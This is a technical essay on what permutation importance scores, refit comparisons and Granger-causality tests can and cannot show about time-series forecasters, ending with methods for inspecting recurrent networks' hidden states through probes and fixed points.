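An input is associated with the target if knowing it alone helps predict the target. It is associated given the other inputs if knowing it improves the prediction when the others are already known. Neither property implies the other. For example, in a series where each value depends only on the one before, lag 2 is associated with the next value but doesn't improve the prediction once lag 1 is known.

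In the less familiar reverse case, each of two features is associated with the target only given the other. For example, suppose power flows through a cable between two regions whenever exactly one of them is windy, and each region is windy half the time, independently of the other. Knowing whether the north is windy leaves the chance of a flow at 50%, but someone who also knows whether the other region is windy can predict perfectly whether power flows.

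The table gives the main results of Ewald and colleagues. Minimizing cross-entropy loss requires accurate probabilities for every possible outcome, while minimizing squared error requires only an accurate mean.

| Result | Condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score not zero | The input is independent of the other inputs among cases with the same outcome | Associated |
| Ordinary score zero | As above, and the input is also independent of the others overall, and the model is optimal for cross-entropy | Not associated |
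| Conditional score not zero | None | Associated given the others |
| Conditional score zero | The model is optimal for cross-entropy | Not associated given the others |
| Refit comparison not zero | Both models are optimal for squared error or cross-entropy | Associated given the others |
| Refit comparison zero | Both models are optimal for cross-entropy | Not associated given the others |

The condition in the first row fails for neighbouring lags, which resemble each other whatever the next value is. It usually fails even for independent inputs. For example, if demand is the sum of a temperature effect and a price effect, then among hours with the same demand, a larger temperature effect means a smaller price effect. The score may still reflect a real association in such cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

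Interpreting a non-zero score from conditional permutation requires no extra condition, which is a strong argument for using the method. However, this holds only when the scores are exact and the replacement values come from the correct distribution. An analyst can only estimate both, and the results also assume independent rows.

### High scores for unrelated inputs

To prove that a non-zero ordinary score does not imply an association, Ewald and colleagues use a model that subtracts one input from an identical copy of it. The target $y$ and the input $x_1$ are independent, each with variance 1, and $x_2 = x_1$. The model's forecast, $x_1 - x_2$, is always 0, so its squared error is 1. After a shuffle of $x_1$, the forecast becomes the difference between two unrelated values, with a variance of 2. The error rises to

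$$\text{Var}(y) + \text{Var}(x_1' - x_2) = 1 + 2 = 3,$$

which gives $x_1$ a score of 2 although it has nothing to do with the target.

The lag columns in Petneházi's windows contain exact copies of this kind. Suppose the series were pure noise with variance 1, and a network added the lag 1 copy of a measurement to its forecast and subtracted the lag 2 copy. The two copies would cancel, and the forecasts would be as good as any, since noise can't be predicted. Shuffling the lag 1 column would raise the mean squared error from 1 to 3, so lag 1 would seem to drive the series.

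Trained models can contain such cancelling terms. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 rows with five inputs. Input 2 was almost a copy of input 1, and neither affected the outcome. A linear model with products of pairs of inputs reached an R-squared of 0.997 on test data, but it included the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. This term alone makes shuffling input 1 raise the squared error by about 2 × 0.36² = 0.26, which is about 25 times the model's total error of 0.0103.

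The ordinary score also missed an association in this simulation. The outcome depended on inputs 4 and 5 and on their product, and input 4 was a noisy copy of input 3. Input 3 alone predicted the outcome well, but its score was close to zero, presumably because the models used input 4 instead.

Ewald and colleagues write that only input 5 is associated with the outcome given all the others, and that the conditional and refit scores correctly found it. By their formula, input 4 is also associated with the outcome given the others, because it contains noise that input 3 lacks and that affects the outcome. Losing input 4 would raise the error of the best possible model by about 0.02, compared with 2.01 for input 5. On a chart scaled to the largest score, input 4's bar would be about 1% as long as input 5's and easy to mistake for zero.

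Making the inputs independent prevents the cancelling terms, but an input can still have a non-zero score without being informative by itself. In the cable example, shuffling the northern wind makes a perfect forecaster wrong half the time, even though the northern wind is informative only in combination with the southern wind.

### Zero scores for inputs that matter

An input that affects the series may score zero because the forecaster was poorly trained. Ewald and colleagues show that this can also happen with the best possible forecaster for squared error. That forecaster predicts the mean, so its predictions don't depend on an input that affects only the spread.

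Suppose a share's daily return always has a mean of 0, with a variance of 1 on calm days and 9 on turbulent ones. Half the days are turbulent, and a flag for scheduled announcements identifies them. The best forecast of the return is 0 every day. Shuffling the flag leaves the mean squared error of that forecast at 5, so the flag scores zero even though it shows whether the next day's variance will be 1 or 9.

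The result changes if the forecaster also predicts the variance. One can then score it by the Gaussian log loss, which for a predicted mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ is

$$\tfrac12\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

apart from a constant. With the right flag, the average loss is 1.05. With a shuffled flag, it is 1.94, mostly because the forecaster expects calm on days that turn out turbulent. The flag's score is now 0.89.

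*Mask2Cause* (Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani, 2026) describes a transformer that learns which series to use for forecasting which others. It was tested on simulated series linked only through their variances. When trained on the Gaussian log loss, it ranked every real link above every absent one, for an AUROC of 1.000. The corresponding version trained on squared error reached 0.521, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The paper did not use permutation, but a permutation score cannot reveal a link that the network never learned. For prices and other series with changing volatility, a low score from a network trained on squared error is therefore no evidence that an input is irrelevant.

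### Permutation and refitting on daily bicycle data

Ewald and colleagues also compared the methods on the Washington bicycle rentals, this time as 731 daily totals with 12 inputs, including the weather. A random forest reached an R-squared of 0.90 on test data. They scored each input by permutation and by a refit comparison. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 ranked in the top six under both methods, but in different positions.

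They conclude from the refit comparison that at least weather situation, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday are associated with rentals given the other inputs. They think the inputs that permutation ranks highest tend to share information with other inputs or may not be associated with rentals at all.

The conclusion from refitting is stronger than the evidence supports. It requires both models to be optimal, but the forests used default settings, and no intervals are reported for these scores. A slightly positive refit score for wind speed could come from chance differences between two forests. The list also leaves out humidity and the number of days, which both methods ranked in the top six. It is safer to conclude only that the two rankings measure different things, as they did for Hooker and Mentch's hourly rentals.

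### Testing Granger causality by permutation

Series X Granger-causes series Y if the past of X improves forecasts of Y beyond what the other available past information gives. That makes Granger causality a form of association given the other inputs, which must include Y's own past. If $Y_{<t}$, $Z_{<t}$ and $X_{<t}$ are the pasts of the target, the other series and the candidate, and $P$ is the best forecast, the condition is

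$$\text{Var}[y_t - P(y_t \mid Y_{<t}, Z_{<t}, X_{<t})] < \text{Var}[y_t - P(y_t \mid Y_{<t}, Z_{<t})].$$

The traditional Granger causality test fits one model with the candidate series and one without it. With neural networks, the two models differ in more than the candidate, because the one without it has fewer inputs to learn from. *Nonlinear Permuted Granger Causality* (Gade and Rodu, 2023) avoids this by shuffling the candidate instead of leaving it out.

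1. Choose enough lags of the target to account for its autocorrelation, and add the other series as further columns.
2. Put the candidate series and its lags in a block of columns, and shuffle the rows of this block together.
3. Pass all the columns through a network layer with random weights that stay fixed throughout.
4. Fit only the output layer, by least squares, and measure the error on data held out from the fit.
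5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 399 shuffles and for the original order, and average the errors over 50 sets of random weights.
6. Report the share of the 400 orderings, including the original, whose error is no higher than the original's.

A share of 0.05 or less counts as evidence of Granger causality. The procedure refits the output layer after every shuffle, unlike ordinary permutation scoring. The refitted network can learn to ignore the shuffled candidate, so the procedure is closer to a refit comparison and avoids most of the extrapolation that distorts ordinary scores.

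Gade and Rodu tested the method on two simulated systems of six series each. One was Lorenz-96, a chaotic model of the atmosphere, and the other was an autoregression whose coefficients change when earlier values cross a threshold. They compared the method with two alternatives, which were to omit the candidate or replace it with random noise. The table shows how often each method detected a real link.

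| System and length | Permuting | Omitting | Replacing by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold model, 250 steps | 91.5% | 75.2% | 98.9% |
| Threshold model, 1,000 steps | 98.5% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Lorenz-96, 250 steps | 97.8% | 2.5% | 100% |
| Lorenz-96, 1,000 steps | 99.2% | 2.0% | 100% |

Replacing the candidate with noise reported nonexistent links far more often than the chosen error rate allowed, even though it looks best here. Permuting the candidate kept false positives close to that rate in the threshold model and deviated from it mildly to moderately in Lorenz-96. Omitting the candidate probably failed in Lorenz-96 because the random layer has only 100 units. With fewer inputs to represent, these units describe the remaining ones better, which hides the loss of the candidate.

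Gade and Rodu measured the errors of the permuted models on held-out data but those of the other two methods on the data used for fitting, so part of the apparent advantage of permuting may come from using held-out data. They also counted any series from the target's own system as a cause, although in Lorenz-96 with six series only three of the other five act on the target directly. Some of the links counted as successes may therefore be indirect.

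They also applied the method to a recording from the auditory cortex of an anesthetized rat, made while a jaguar's mating call played. The candidates were the jaguar call and two sounds absent from that trial, those of a humpback whale and a frog. The jaguar call had a share of 0.0025, the lowest possible with 400 orderings, so the method identified the right sound. The other two had shares of 1.000 and 0.4425.

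Gade and Rodu describe this as a farcical example that any suitable method should solve. The value of 1.000 is concerning because it means the real order of an irrelevant sound gave worse forecasts than all 399 shuffles, which should happen once in 400 tests. Shuffling single rows turns a smooth sound into noise, so the original order may stand out for reasons unrelated to the neuron. Here this difference in smoothness made the test too cautious, but with another sound it might produce a false link. Moving the sound in blocks or shifting it in time would keep it smooth.

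### The permutation check in TCDF

Other methods use permutation without refitting the model. *Causal Discovery with Attention-Based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Nauta, Bucur and Seifert, 2019) presents TCDF, a framework that draws a graph of which series cause which others. It trains one convolutional network per target, and each network learns an attention score for every input series. Series with high scores become potential causes. TCDF then shuffles each potential cause in time, runs the trained network again and keeps the series as a "true cause" only if the error rises enough.

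What counts as enough depends on how much the network improved during training. Let $L_1$ be the loss after the first round of training, $L_G$ the final loss and $L_I$ the loss after the shuffle. TCDF keeps the series if

$$L_1 - L_I \le s\,(L_1 - L_G),$$

where $s$ is 0.8 by default. In other words, the shuffle has to undo at least a fifth of the improvement. If the loss fell from 1.0 to 0.4, the shuffled loss must reach 0.52. But if the same network had started with worse random weights and a first loss of 2.0, the shuffled loss would have to reach 0.72. A series with a shuffled loss of 0.6 would be a cause in one case and not in the other, although the trained network is the same.

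Nauta and colleagues prefer shuffling an input to removing it because a network may rely more on an input only because it has the same range of values as the target. Standardising the inputs would solve this more directly. They also argue that the network needs no retraining because shuffling does not change the distribution of the data. Shuffling does preserve the distribution of the series on its own, but it changes how the values relate to the other series and to neighbouring values in the same series. The check therefore has all the weaknesses of an ordinary score, and it tests whether a network relies on a series, not whether the series adds information.

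In *Causal Discovery with Inverted Self-attention for Multivariate Time Series*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the permutation check to a transformer's candidate links, again without retraining. On simulated financial data, 67% of the links their method reported were real, and it found 51% of the real links. The corresponding figures for TCDF were 52% and 31%. So a third of the links that passed the check were false, even in a simulation. Liu and colleagues also tested altered versions of the method, but none without the permutation check, so the check's contribution is unknown.

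### Whether prediction alone reveals structure

Both methods add an input-selection mechanism to the forecasting network. In *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, Sultan and Ombao (2025) tested whether an ordinary network learns Granger-causal links just by training to predict all the series at once. They set one series to zero in the trained network's inputs and measured how much worse the network forecast another. They repeated this many times with dropout left on, which varies the forecasts.

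Sultan and Ombao tried three structures, each with three series of 1,000 steps. In a fork, A affects both B and C. In a collider, A and B both affect C. In a chain, A affects B and B affects C. The method ranked the links perfectly in the fork and the collider, but its mean AUROC on the chain was 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.18. They conclude that a well-regularized network can learn the true structure without a penalty that forces it to select inputs.

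The evidence supports this only for easy cases. Each result is an average over three datasets with a few possible links. The simulated effects are never negative, so setting a cause to zero also lowers the average forecast, which makes the link easier to detect than the lost information alone would. In the fork, the network also had the common cause among its inputs, but real data often lacks it.

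### Common causes

Hot weather increases ice-cream sales on the same day and electricity demand on the next, since buildings take time to heat up. Let $T_t$ be today's temperature, measured as the deviation from normal for the season, with variance 1 and independent from day to day. Ice-cream sales $s_t$ and tomorrow's demand $d_{t+1}$ are

$$s_t = T_t + u_t, \qquad d_{t+1} = T_t + v_{t+1},$$

where the noise terms have variances of 0.25 and 0.5. If temperature is not among the inputs, the best forecast of demand is 0.8 times ice-cream sales. The table shows what happens to the importance of ice cream when the forecaster also receives the temperature.

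| Temperature input | Permutation score of ice cream | Refit comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Measured with an error variance of 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Exact | 0 | 0 |

If the model leaves out temperature, ice-cream sales Granger-cause demand, because past sales improve the forecast. Neither conditional permutation nor more data would change this. But closing every ice-cream shop would ruin the forecasts without changing demand.

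A feature with no effect of its own can still score above zero when the model includes the common cause, if that cause is measured poorly. In the second row, the temperature comes from a weather station some distance away and is slightly wrong, so ice-cream sales provide extra information about the actual temperature. Both the permutation score and the refit comparison remain above zero, and an analyst who had controlled for the recorded temperature might wrongly conclude that ice-cream sales have an effect of their own.

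Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden common cause can mislead TCDF. If an unmeasured series affects series A after one step and series B after four, TCDF will report that A causes B with a delay of three steps. If the two delays are equal, TCDF can recognise the hidden cause, because A and B then appear to cause each other instantly, which is impossible. Muhammad and colleagues list the absence of hidden common causes among the assumptions needed to interpret their links as causal. When they hid a common cause, the scores of false links rose in linear systems but hardly changed in Lorenz-96.

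Recent lags probably scored high in Petneházi's forecasts, which had no weather inputs, for a similar reason. A dry, warm afternoon increases rentals at both 5 p.m. and 6 p.m., so the network can use the earlier count as a proxy for the weather, even though the earlier rentals hardly cause the later ones.

### Indirect effects

A cause can also have a score of zero. Suppose rain in the hills raises a river's upper gauge a day later and its lower gauge the day after that. Daily rainfall has variance 1, each effect has a coefficient of 1, and each gauge adds a little noise. If a forecaster of the lower gauge uses only rainfall, rainfall's score is 2. If the upper gauge is also an input, the best forecaster ignores rainfall, and rainfall's score is 0 even though rain still raises the river. The score now measures only what rainfall adds to a forecast that already uses the upper gauge.

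*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a preprint from July, asks whether importance scores can separate direct from indirect influence inside a model. It uses three models with two lags, where $x_1$ is the older value and $x_2$ the newer:

$$f_1 = \beta x_2, \qquad f_2 = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1, \qquad f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma(x_2 - \delta x_1).$$

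For the first two models, the newer value is $\delta$ times the older one plus noise. For the third, there is no noise, so $x_2 = \delta x_1$ and the term in brackets is always zero. On real data, $f_3$ therefore makes the same forecasts as $f_1$. The older value should score zero in $f_1$ and $f_3$ and above zero in $f_2$. The table shows its scores under several methods from the preprint. It also shows the permutation score, which is not in the preprint and was calculated from the formulas.

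| Method | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Saliency (the size of the slope) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT and WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary permutation | 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 |

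To derive the permutation score in $f_3$, replace $x_1$ by a shuffled value $x_1'$. The forecast changes by $-\gamma\delta(x_1'-x_1)$. If the forecast errors are unrelated to the inputs, the score is the mean square of this change:

$$S_1 = 2\gamma^2\delta^2\,\text{Var}(x_1).$$

The saliency scores of 0.50 and 0.25 imply that $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are both 0.5 in size. With a variance of 1, the older value's permutation score is 2 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.125, even though removing the whole bracket would not change any real forecast. The shuffle creates pairs in which $x_2$ no longer equals $\delta x_1$, and the bracket affects the forecast only for those pairs. Shuffling both values together keeps the bracket at zero and gives $f_1$ and $f_3$ the same joint score, $2\beta^2\delta^2\,\text{Var}(x_1)$.

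FIT and WinIT replace a value with one that is plausible given other data. They avoid the false finding in $f_3$ but miss the real influence in $f_2$. Dynamask replaces values with a smoothed version of the series and detects the influence in $f_2$ with a score of 0.01. The preprint counts this as correct, although it counts the same score for TS-MULE in $f_1$ as a false finding.

Two of the preprint's theoretical claims also need correcting. It argues that every version of SHAP gives the older value a non-zero score in a model like $f_1$, but KernelSHAP scores that value at 0.00 in the preprint's own experiment. The argument works only for versions that let the older value stand in for the newer one. The preprint also draws a direct link from the newer value in $f_3$, but by its own definition $f_3$ has no direct links, because each of the two values determines the other exactly.

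### Sampling that is too coarse

The time between measurements also affects what a score can detect. Suppose $x$ affects $y$ after ten minutes with a coefficient of 1. It has variance 1, and its autocorrelation is multiplied by 0.8 every ten minutes. With a reading every ten minutes, the best forecaster gives $x$ a score of 2. With hourly readings, the latest available value of $x$ is 50 minutes older than the one that matters. Its correlation with that value is $0.8^5 = 0.33$, and the score falls to

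$$2 \times 0.33^2 \approx 0.21.$$

If $x$ changed faster, the score would be practically zero even if the effect were strong. Nauta and colleagues let TCDF use the current value of the other series so it can find effects that occur within one time step. This helps detect a link between the two series, but without a time lag, the order of the values can't show which series affects the other.

### Which claims a score can support

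The claims below run from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim about the process | Relevant measure | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The input helps to predict the series | The error of a model with this input alone, against a constant forecast | A later test period and a block-bootstrap interval |
| The input Granger-causes the series, given the other inputs | A conditional score or refit comparison above zero | The series' own past among the inputs, and the same result from several trained networks |
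| The input adds nothing to the others | A conditional score or refit comparison near zero, using a loss that covers the whole distribution | A narrow interval, and the same result from other accurate models |
| The input affects the series directly | As for Granger causality | Good measurements of common causes and intermediate steps, at short enough intervals |
| Changing the input would change the series | No score is sufficient | An experiment, or knowledge of the mechanism that rules out other explanations |

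The table omits the ordinary permutation score of a single input because that score describes the forecaster rather than the process behind the series. It is still useful for choosing which inputs to test further. However, if a group of inputs is independent of all the inputs outside it, ordinary and conditional permutation of the whole group are equivalent, so a joint score above zero is evidence that the group adds information. A group of all the recent lags comes closer to this independence than any single lag, though it will rarely be fully independent of the season and the weather.

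Decisions often depend on the last claim in the table. A utility may want to know whether raising evening prices would reduce demand. In past records, prices are high when demand is high, because expensive power stations start up only when the cheaper ones are fully used. So a forecaster may rely heavily on price and predict more demand when the price rises. To learn what a price increase would do, the utility would have to change prices for reasons unrelated to expected demand, for example by choosing evenings or customers at random.

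## What a score leaves unexplained about a recurrent network

A permutation score is one average per input over a whole test period, so it does not show whether the input raises or lowers the forecasts, how it interacts with other inputs, or which forecasts depend on it. Other methods can fill many of these gaps, but learning how the network stores and combines its inputs requires looking at the hidden state.

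### What one average omits

Suppose two independent inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and three forecasters each predict their own series perfectly. Their permutation scores are as follows.

| Forecast | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $x_2 - x_1$ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The three forecasters have identical single scores, but a rise in $x_1$ raises the first forecast, lowers the second, and raises or lowers the third depending on the sign of $x_2$. The joint score reveals the interaction in the third forecaster because it differs from the sum of the single scores. The two would be equal for independent inputs whose effects add up, although correlated inputs such as neighbouring lags can break this rule without any interaction. No permutation score in the table distinguishes the first two forecasters.

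The average also does not show when an input matters. An input with a coefficient of 1 every day scores 2, and so does an input with a coefficient of 2 on a random quarter of days and 0 on the rest. An analyst can see this difference by recording the rise in error for each row and averaging it separately by hour, season or type of day.

Single rows are harder to interpret. If a linear forecaster with coefficient $b$ is exactly right about row $t$, the average rise over many replacements is

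$$b^2\bigl(\text{Var}(x) + (x_t-\bar x)^2\bigr).$$

If $b$ and the variance are both 1, this is 5 when the input is two standard deviations from its mean, and still 1 when the input is at its mean.

### Attribution to single forecasts

*TempShap* divides the error of one forecast among the individual values in its input window, such as the temperature six hours ago.

1. Replace every value in the window by that input's training mean, and record the squared error at one step of the horizon.
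2. Restore the real values one at a time in a random order, and record how much each restoration reduces the error.
3. Do the same in the reverse order, repeat with further random orders, and average the reductions for each value.

For example, let the forecast be the sum of two values, 2 and 1, whose means are 0, and let the outcome be 3. With both values masked, the squared error is 9. Restoring the 2 first reduces it by 8, and restoring the 1 then reduces it by 1. In the reverse order, the 1 reduces the error by 5 and the 2 by 4. The average reductions are 6 for the 2 and 3 for the 1, which add up to 9. Masking one value at a time in the complete window would give scores of only 4 and 1.

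In a simulation with information placed at known time steps, the method located it to within half a step. In another simulation, a network received two noisy copies of the same signal, correlated at 0.98. Removing one value at a time gave the pair an importance equal to 50% of its joint value, while *TempShap* gave it 104%. At a correlation of 0.20, the results varied too much to distinguish the two methods.

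The paper also tested its ranking by deleting values from real data in order of importance and measuring how quickly the forecasts deteriorated. The ranking did better than one-at-a-time removal in 26 of 27 trained models. The advantage disappeared when the test replaced deleted values with plausible ones instead of means. Since the ranking also relies on means, part of the advantage may come from using the same replacement in both the ranking and the test.

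A positive score in this method means that an input value made the forecast more accurate, not that it raised the forecast. The method also needs the outcome, so it can explain an error only once the outcome is known. Dividing the forecast among the input values, instead of its error, shows direction and doesn't require the outcome. Neither version shows interactions. If the forecast is the product of two inputs with values 2 and 3, and both inputs have a mean of 0, each value receives 3, as if the network had added two contributions of 3.

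An importance score doesn't show whether an input raised or lowered a forecast, so it can hide unexpected behaviour. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* explains a week of hourly load forecasts for a German grid operator. Cold weather raised the forecasts, as expected, but the holiday input surprisingly raised them on ordinary weekdays in December. According to the paper, the model had learned low demand as the default for December and treated days without a holiday as exceptions.

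This detail takes much more computation. The climate data in *TempShap* have 14 inputs over 24 time steps, or 336 values per window, so exact results would require evaluating $2^{336}$ combinations. Restoring the values one at a time in a single order takes 337 forward passes. Using 32 orders and their reverses takes 21,568 passes per window, compared with 421 per forecast for 30 ordinary shuffles of each of the 14 inputs. For the German load data, a standard explainer took 484 seconds per explanation. The paper's own transformer took 0.6 seconds because it had learned to forecast from incomplete inputs, but training it this way took several times longer.

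Gradients are a cheaper alternative. Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*, measure the importance of the value $k$ steps back by how strongly the forecasts respond to it. Let $s_{tjk}$ be the slope of forecast $t$ with respect to the value of input $j$ at that step. The importance is

$$\gamma_k \propto \sum_{j}\bigl(\operatorname{mean}_t\, s_{tjk}^2\bigr)^{1/2},$$

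where the mean runs over all windows and the sum over all inputs. They then rescale the results to add up to 100. On 25,000 rows of credit-card data, gradients for each input took half a second, compared with six hours for LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction. But squaring removes the direction again, and a gradient takes no account of how much the input actually varies. Horel and colleagues leave interactions to future work, and their experiments use only networks without recurrence, so the lag formula itself remains untested there.

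### Two networks with the same function

Consider a recurrent unit that keeps 0.8 of its state at each step and adds 0.2 of the new value:

$$h_t = 0.8\,h_{t-1} + 0.2\,x_t.$$

If the state starts at 0 and the forecast is the last state of a 16-step window, repeated substitution gives

$$\hat y = 0.2\,x_{16} + 0.16\,x_{15} + 0.128\,x_{14} + \dots + 0.2\times 0.8^{15}\,x_1.$$

A feed-forward layer with the 16 fixed weights 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on makes exactly the same forecast as the recurrent network for every window. The layer has no state and processes all 16 values at once.

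The two networks therefore have the same permutation scores, whatever the data, the error measure or the shuffling scheme. Each score is an average of terms

$$L\bigl(y_t, f(x'_t)\bigr) - L\bigl(y_t, f(x_t)\bigr),$$

where $L$ is the error, $x_t$ the real window and $x'_t$ the shuffled one. The weights affect these terms only through the function $f$. If the values are independent with variance 1, the latest value scores 0.08 in both networks, the one before it 0.051 and the next 0.033. Gradients with respect to the inputs and the attributions in *TempShap* are also identical, because they too depend only on $f$.

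Yet the networks differ in ways that might matter to an engineer. Resetting the recurrent unit's state after step 8 erases the effect of the first half of the window, while the feed-forward layer has no state to reset. Changing 0.8 to 0.9 alters the influence of every past value, whereas changing one feed-forward weight alters the influence of only one value. The recurrent unit can also process a 17th step without any new weights.

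Knowing that a network is recurrent is also not enough to determine how it computes its forecast. A third network could have 16 hidden units arranged as a delay line, where the first unit stores the newest value and each unit passes its value to the next at every step. A weighted sum of the units then gives the same forecast. This network stores 16 separate values instead of the single unit's running average.

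The argument requires the functions to agree on the shuffled windows as well as the real ones. Networks that agree only on real data can have different scores, and models with different mechanisms often have roughly similar scores, as the transformer and random forest did in the solar proton study. Scores can still rule out some mechanisms. If shuffling the first row of a window makes an LSTM's forecasts worse, the network must carry information from that row in its state, because the row can affect the forecast only through the state. The score does not show what that information is or which entries of the state hold it.

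Simplified copies of a forecaster have the same limit. In *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations*, Tunyi (2026) imitates a network with a table of transition probabilities between coarse ranges of values. Tunyi acknowledges that this approximates the network's predictions and does not extract a hidden structure from it. To decide how much history the table needs, the method keeps the last $K$ steps of each window, replaces the earlier ones with a baseline and finds the smallest $K$ at which the forecasts hardly change on average. For an air-quality model with a 24-step window, this gave four steps. Tunyi describes the model as provably insensitive to anything older, but the average change can be small even when forecasts for a few windows change a lot. The test would also give the same $K$ for all three networks above.

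### Three rankings of a runoff model's inputs

Weights contain information about the mechanism, but they are hard to use. *A Multi-Timestep LSTM Ensemble regressor for Enhanced Short-Term Runoff Prediction* (Saadatfar, Eshghi and Behdani, 2026) ranks the same 17 inputs by permutation, by average absolute gradient and by the weights that connect each input to the LSTM gates. Its forecaster combines five LSTMs, with windows of two to six days, to predict the daily flow of the Ajichay River in north-west Iran. It reached an R-squared of 0.81 in the test year 2017 and 0.91 in 2018. The table gives the ranks of 11 inputs, with the four elevation zones in order.

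| Input | Permutation | Gradients | Gate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day mean of runoff | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| Three-day standard deviation of runoff | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Previous day's runoff | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Temperature, zones 1 to 4 | 16, 17, 14, 15 | 9, 7, 5, 10 | 5, 4, 3, 2 |
| Precipitation, zones 1 to 4 | 8, 9, 12, 13 | 15, 14, 16, 13 | 1, 13, 6, 8 |

Permutation and gradients both rank recent runoff as most important, and their ranks across all 17 inputs have a correlation of 0.43. The ranks from the gate weights correlate negatively with both, at −0.54 for permutation and −0.20 for gradients.

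Duplicated inputs probably explain part of the disagreement. In the study's data summary, the average, highest and lowest temperatures in zone 1 all exceed those in zone 2 by 1.95 °C, and the other zones also differ by constants. The highest precipitation rises by about 14% from each zone to the next. So the four temperature columns look like one series shifted by different constants, and the four precipitation columns look like one series multiplied by them. Saadatfar and colleagues rescaled every input to run from 0 to 1, which would make such copies identical.

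When inputs are identical, a gate depends only on the sum of their weights. Weights of 5 and −4 on two copies have the same effect as weights of 0.5 and 0.5. If the precipitation columns are copies, the differences among their ranks of 1, 13, 6 and 8 are due to chance in training.

Copies of an input also reduce its permutation score more than they reduce its gradient. If a linear forecaster spreads a coefficient $b$ evenly over four copies, the gradient for each is $b/4$, a quarter of the total. The permutation score of each is $2(b/4)^2\,\text{Var}(x)$, a sixteenth of the joint score. This could be why temperature ranks 5th to 10th by gradients but 14th to 17th by permutation. A joint score for the four columns would test this explanation.

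Even without copies, a large gate weight may not affect the forecast, because the gate may control an entry that doesn't affect the output. Saadatfar and colleagues nevertheless combine the three rankings into one. The combined ranking puts the temperature in zone 3 above the three-day mean of runoff, which came first by one of the two methods that measure the model's behaviour and second by the other. Their permutation result is also uncertain, because they describe the method as removing each input from the model and do not explain what replaced it.

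### Reading quantities from the cell state

Hydrologists have looked inside LSTMs by comparing their memory with water stored in snow and soil. Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, trained two LSTMs with ten memory cells each to predict river flow from a year of daily weather, one for a snowy river basin and one for a basin without snow. They correlated each cell with the snow and soil water simulated by an established hydrological model. Several cells had correlations above 0.5, even though neither network had received any snow or soil data.

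In the snowy basin, integrated gradients traced the value of the cell that best matched the snow store back to the weather. Precipitation raised the cell's value and solar radiation lowered it, both only when temperatures were around or below freezing. The value grew in autumn and fell as temperatures rose. This result comes from a single year-long window, so it is more an illustration than a test.

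They also used integrated gradients to measure how many past days influenced each forecast. In the snowy basin, fewer than 10 to 20 days influenced summer forecasts, but 140 to 150 days influenced forecasts during the spring melt, reaching back roughly to the first snow. A permutation score averaged over the year would not show this difference.

Kratzert and colleagues found their correlations hard to interpret in detail. For example, cells matched the groundwater store better in the basin where groundwater contributes less to the river, and the researchers could not explain why. Comparing one cell at a time can also miss a quantity that the network spreads over several cells.

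In *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) addressed this with a probe, a linear regression that predicts a known quantity from all the cell states together. They trained one LSTM on 669 British river catchments, froze it, and fitted one probe for each of four soil layers. Each probe used the same coefficients for every catchment. From the top layer down, the probes' predictions had median correlations of 0.85, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.77 with soil moisture from a separate land-surface dataset. As a check, they paired the cell states with soil moisture from other catchments or other dates, and the correlations fell.

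The snow probe's median correlation was 0.84 across 33 snowy catchments. This corresponds to about 71% of the variance, although Lees and colleagues interpret it as 84%. They found no snow signal when they fitted the probe to all 669 catchments, most of which have little snow. The soil probes tracked changes over time but not each catchment's average wetness, which more flexible probes recovered.

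A probe can find only quantities that the analyst already has data for, and finding one in the state does not show that the forecast depends on it. In the delay line, a linear probe could recover the value from five steps ago, a three-step average or any other weighted sum of the 16 values, but the forecast uses only one such sum. Soil moisture is largely a smoothed record of past weather, so a probe could also recover it from a network that only stored weather averages. Fitting the same probe to an untrained LSTM, or to plain running averages of the weather, would show how much of the correlation comes from what the network learned.

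*Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (Wang, 2026) avoids the problem by using recurrent models whose states represent amounts of stored water. LSTM-like gates control the flows, and the equations conserve water mass. On five of six measures, models limited to two states that share information had lower median errors than models with up to five separate states. The design fixes what each state means, but these models do not explain an ordinary LSTM that is already trained.

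### Fixed points

Probes describe what a state contains at one moment. To study how the state changes, Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box: Low-dimensional dynamics in high-dimensional recurrent neural networks*, look for fixed points, which are states that the network would keep unchanged if its input stayed constant. Let $F(h, x)$ be the next hidden state. The procedure is to hold $x$ fixed and search from many starting states for values of $h$ that minimise

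$$q(h) = \tfrac12\,\lVert F(h,x) - h\rVert^2.$$

A value of zero marks a fixed point, where the state does not move, and a small value marks a slow point, where it hardly moves. Near each point, the analyst approximates the network with a linear system, whose eigenvalues show how quickly small disturbances grow or fade in different directions.

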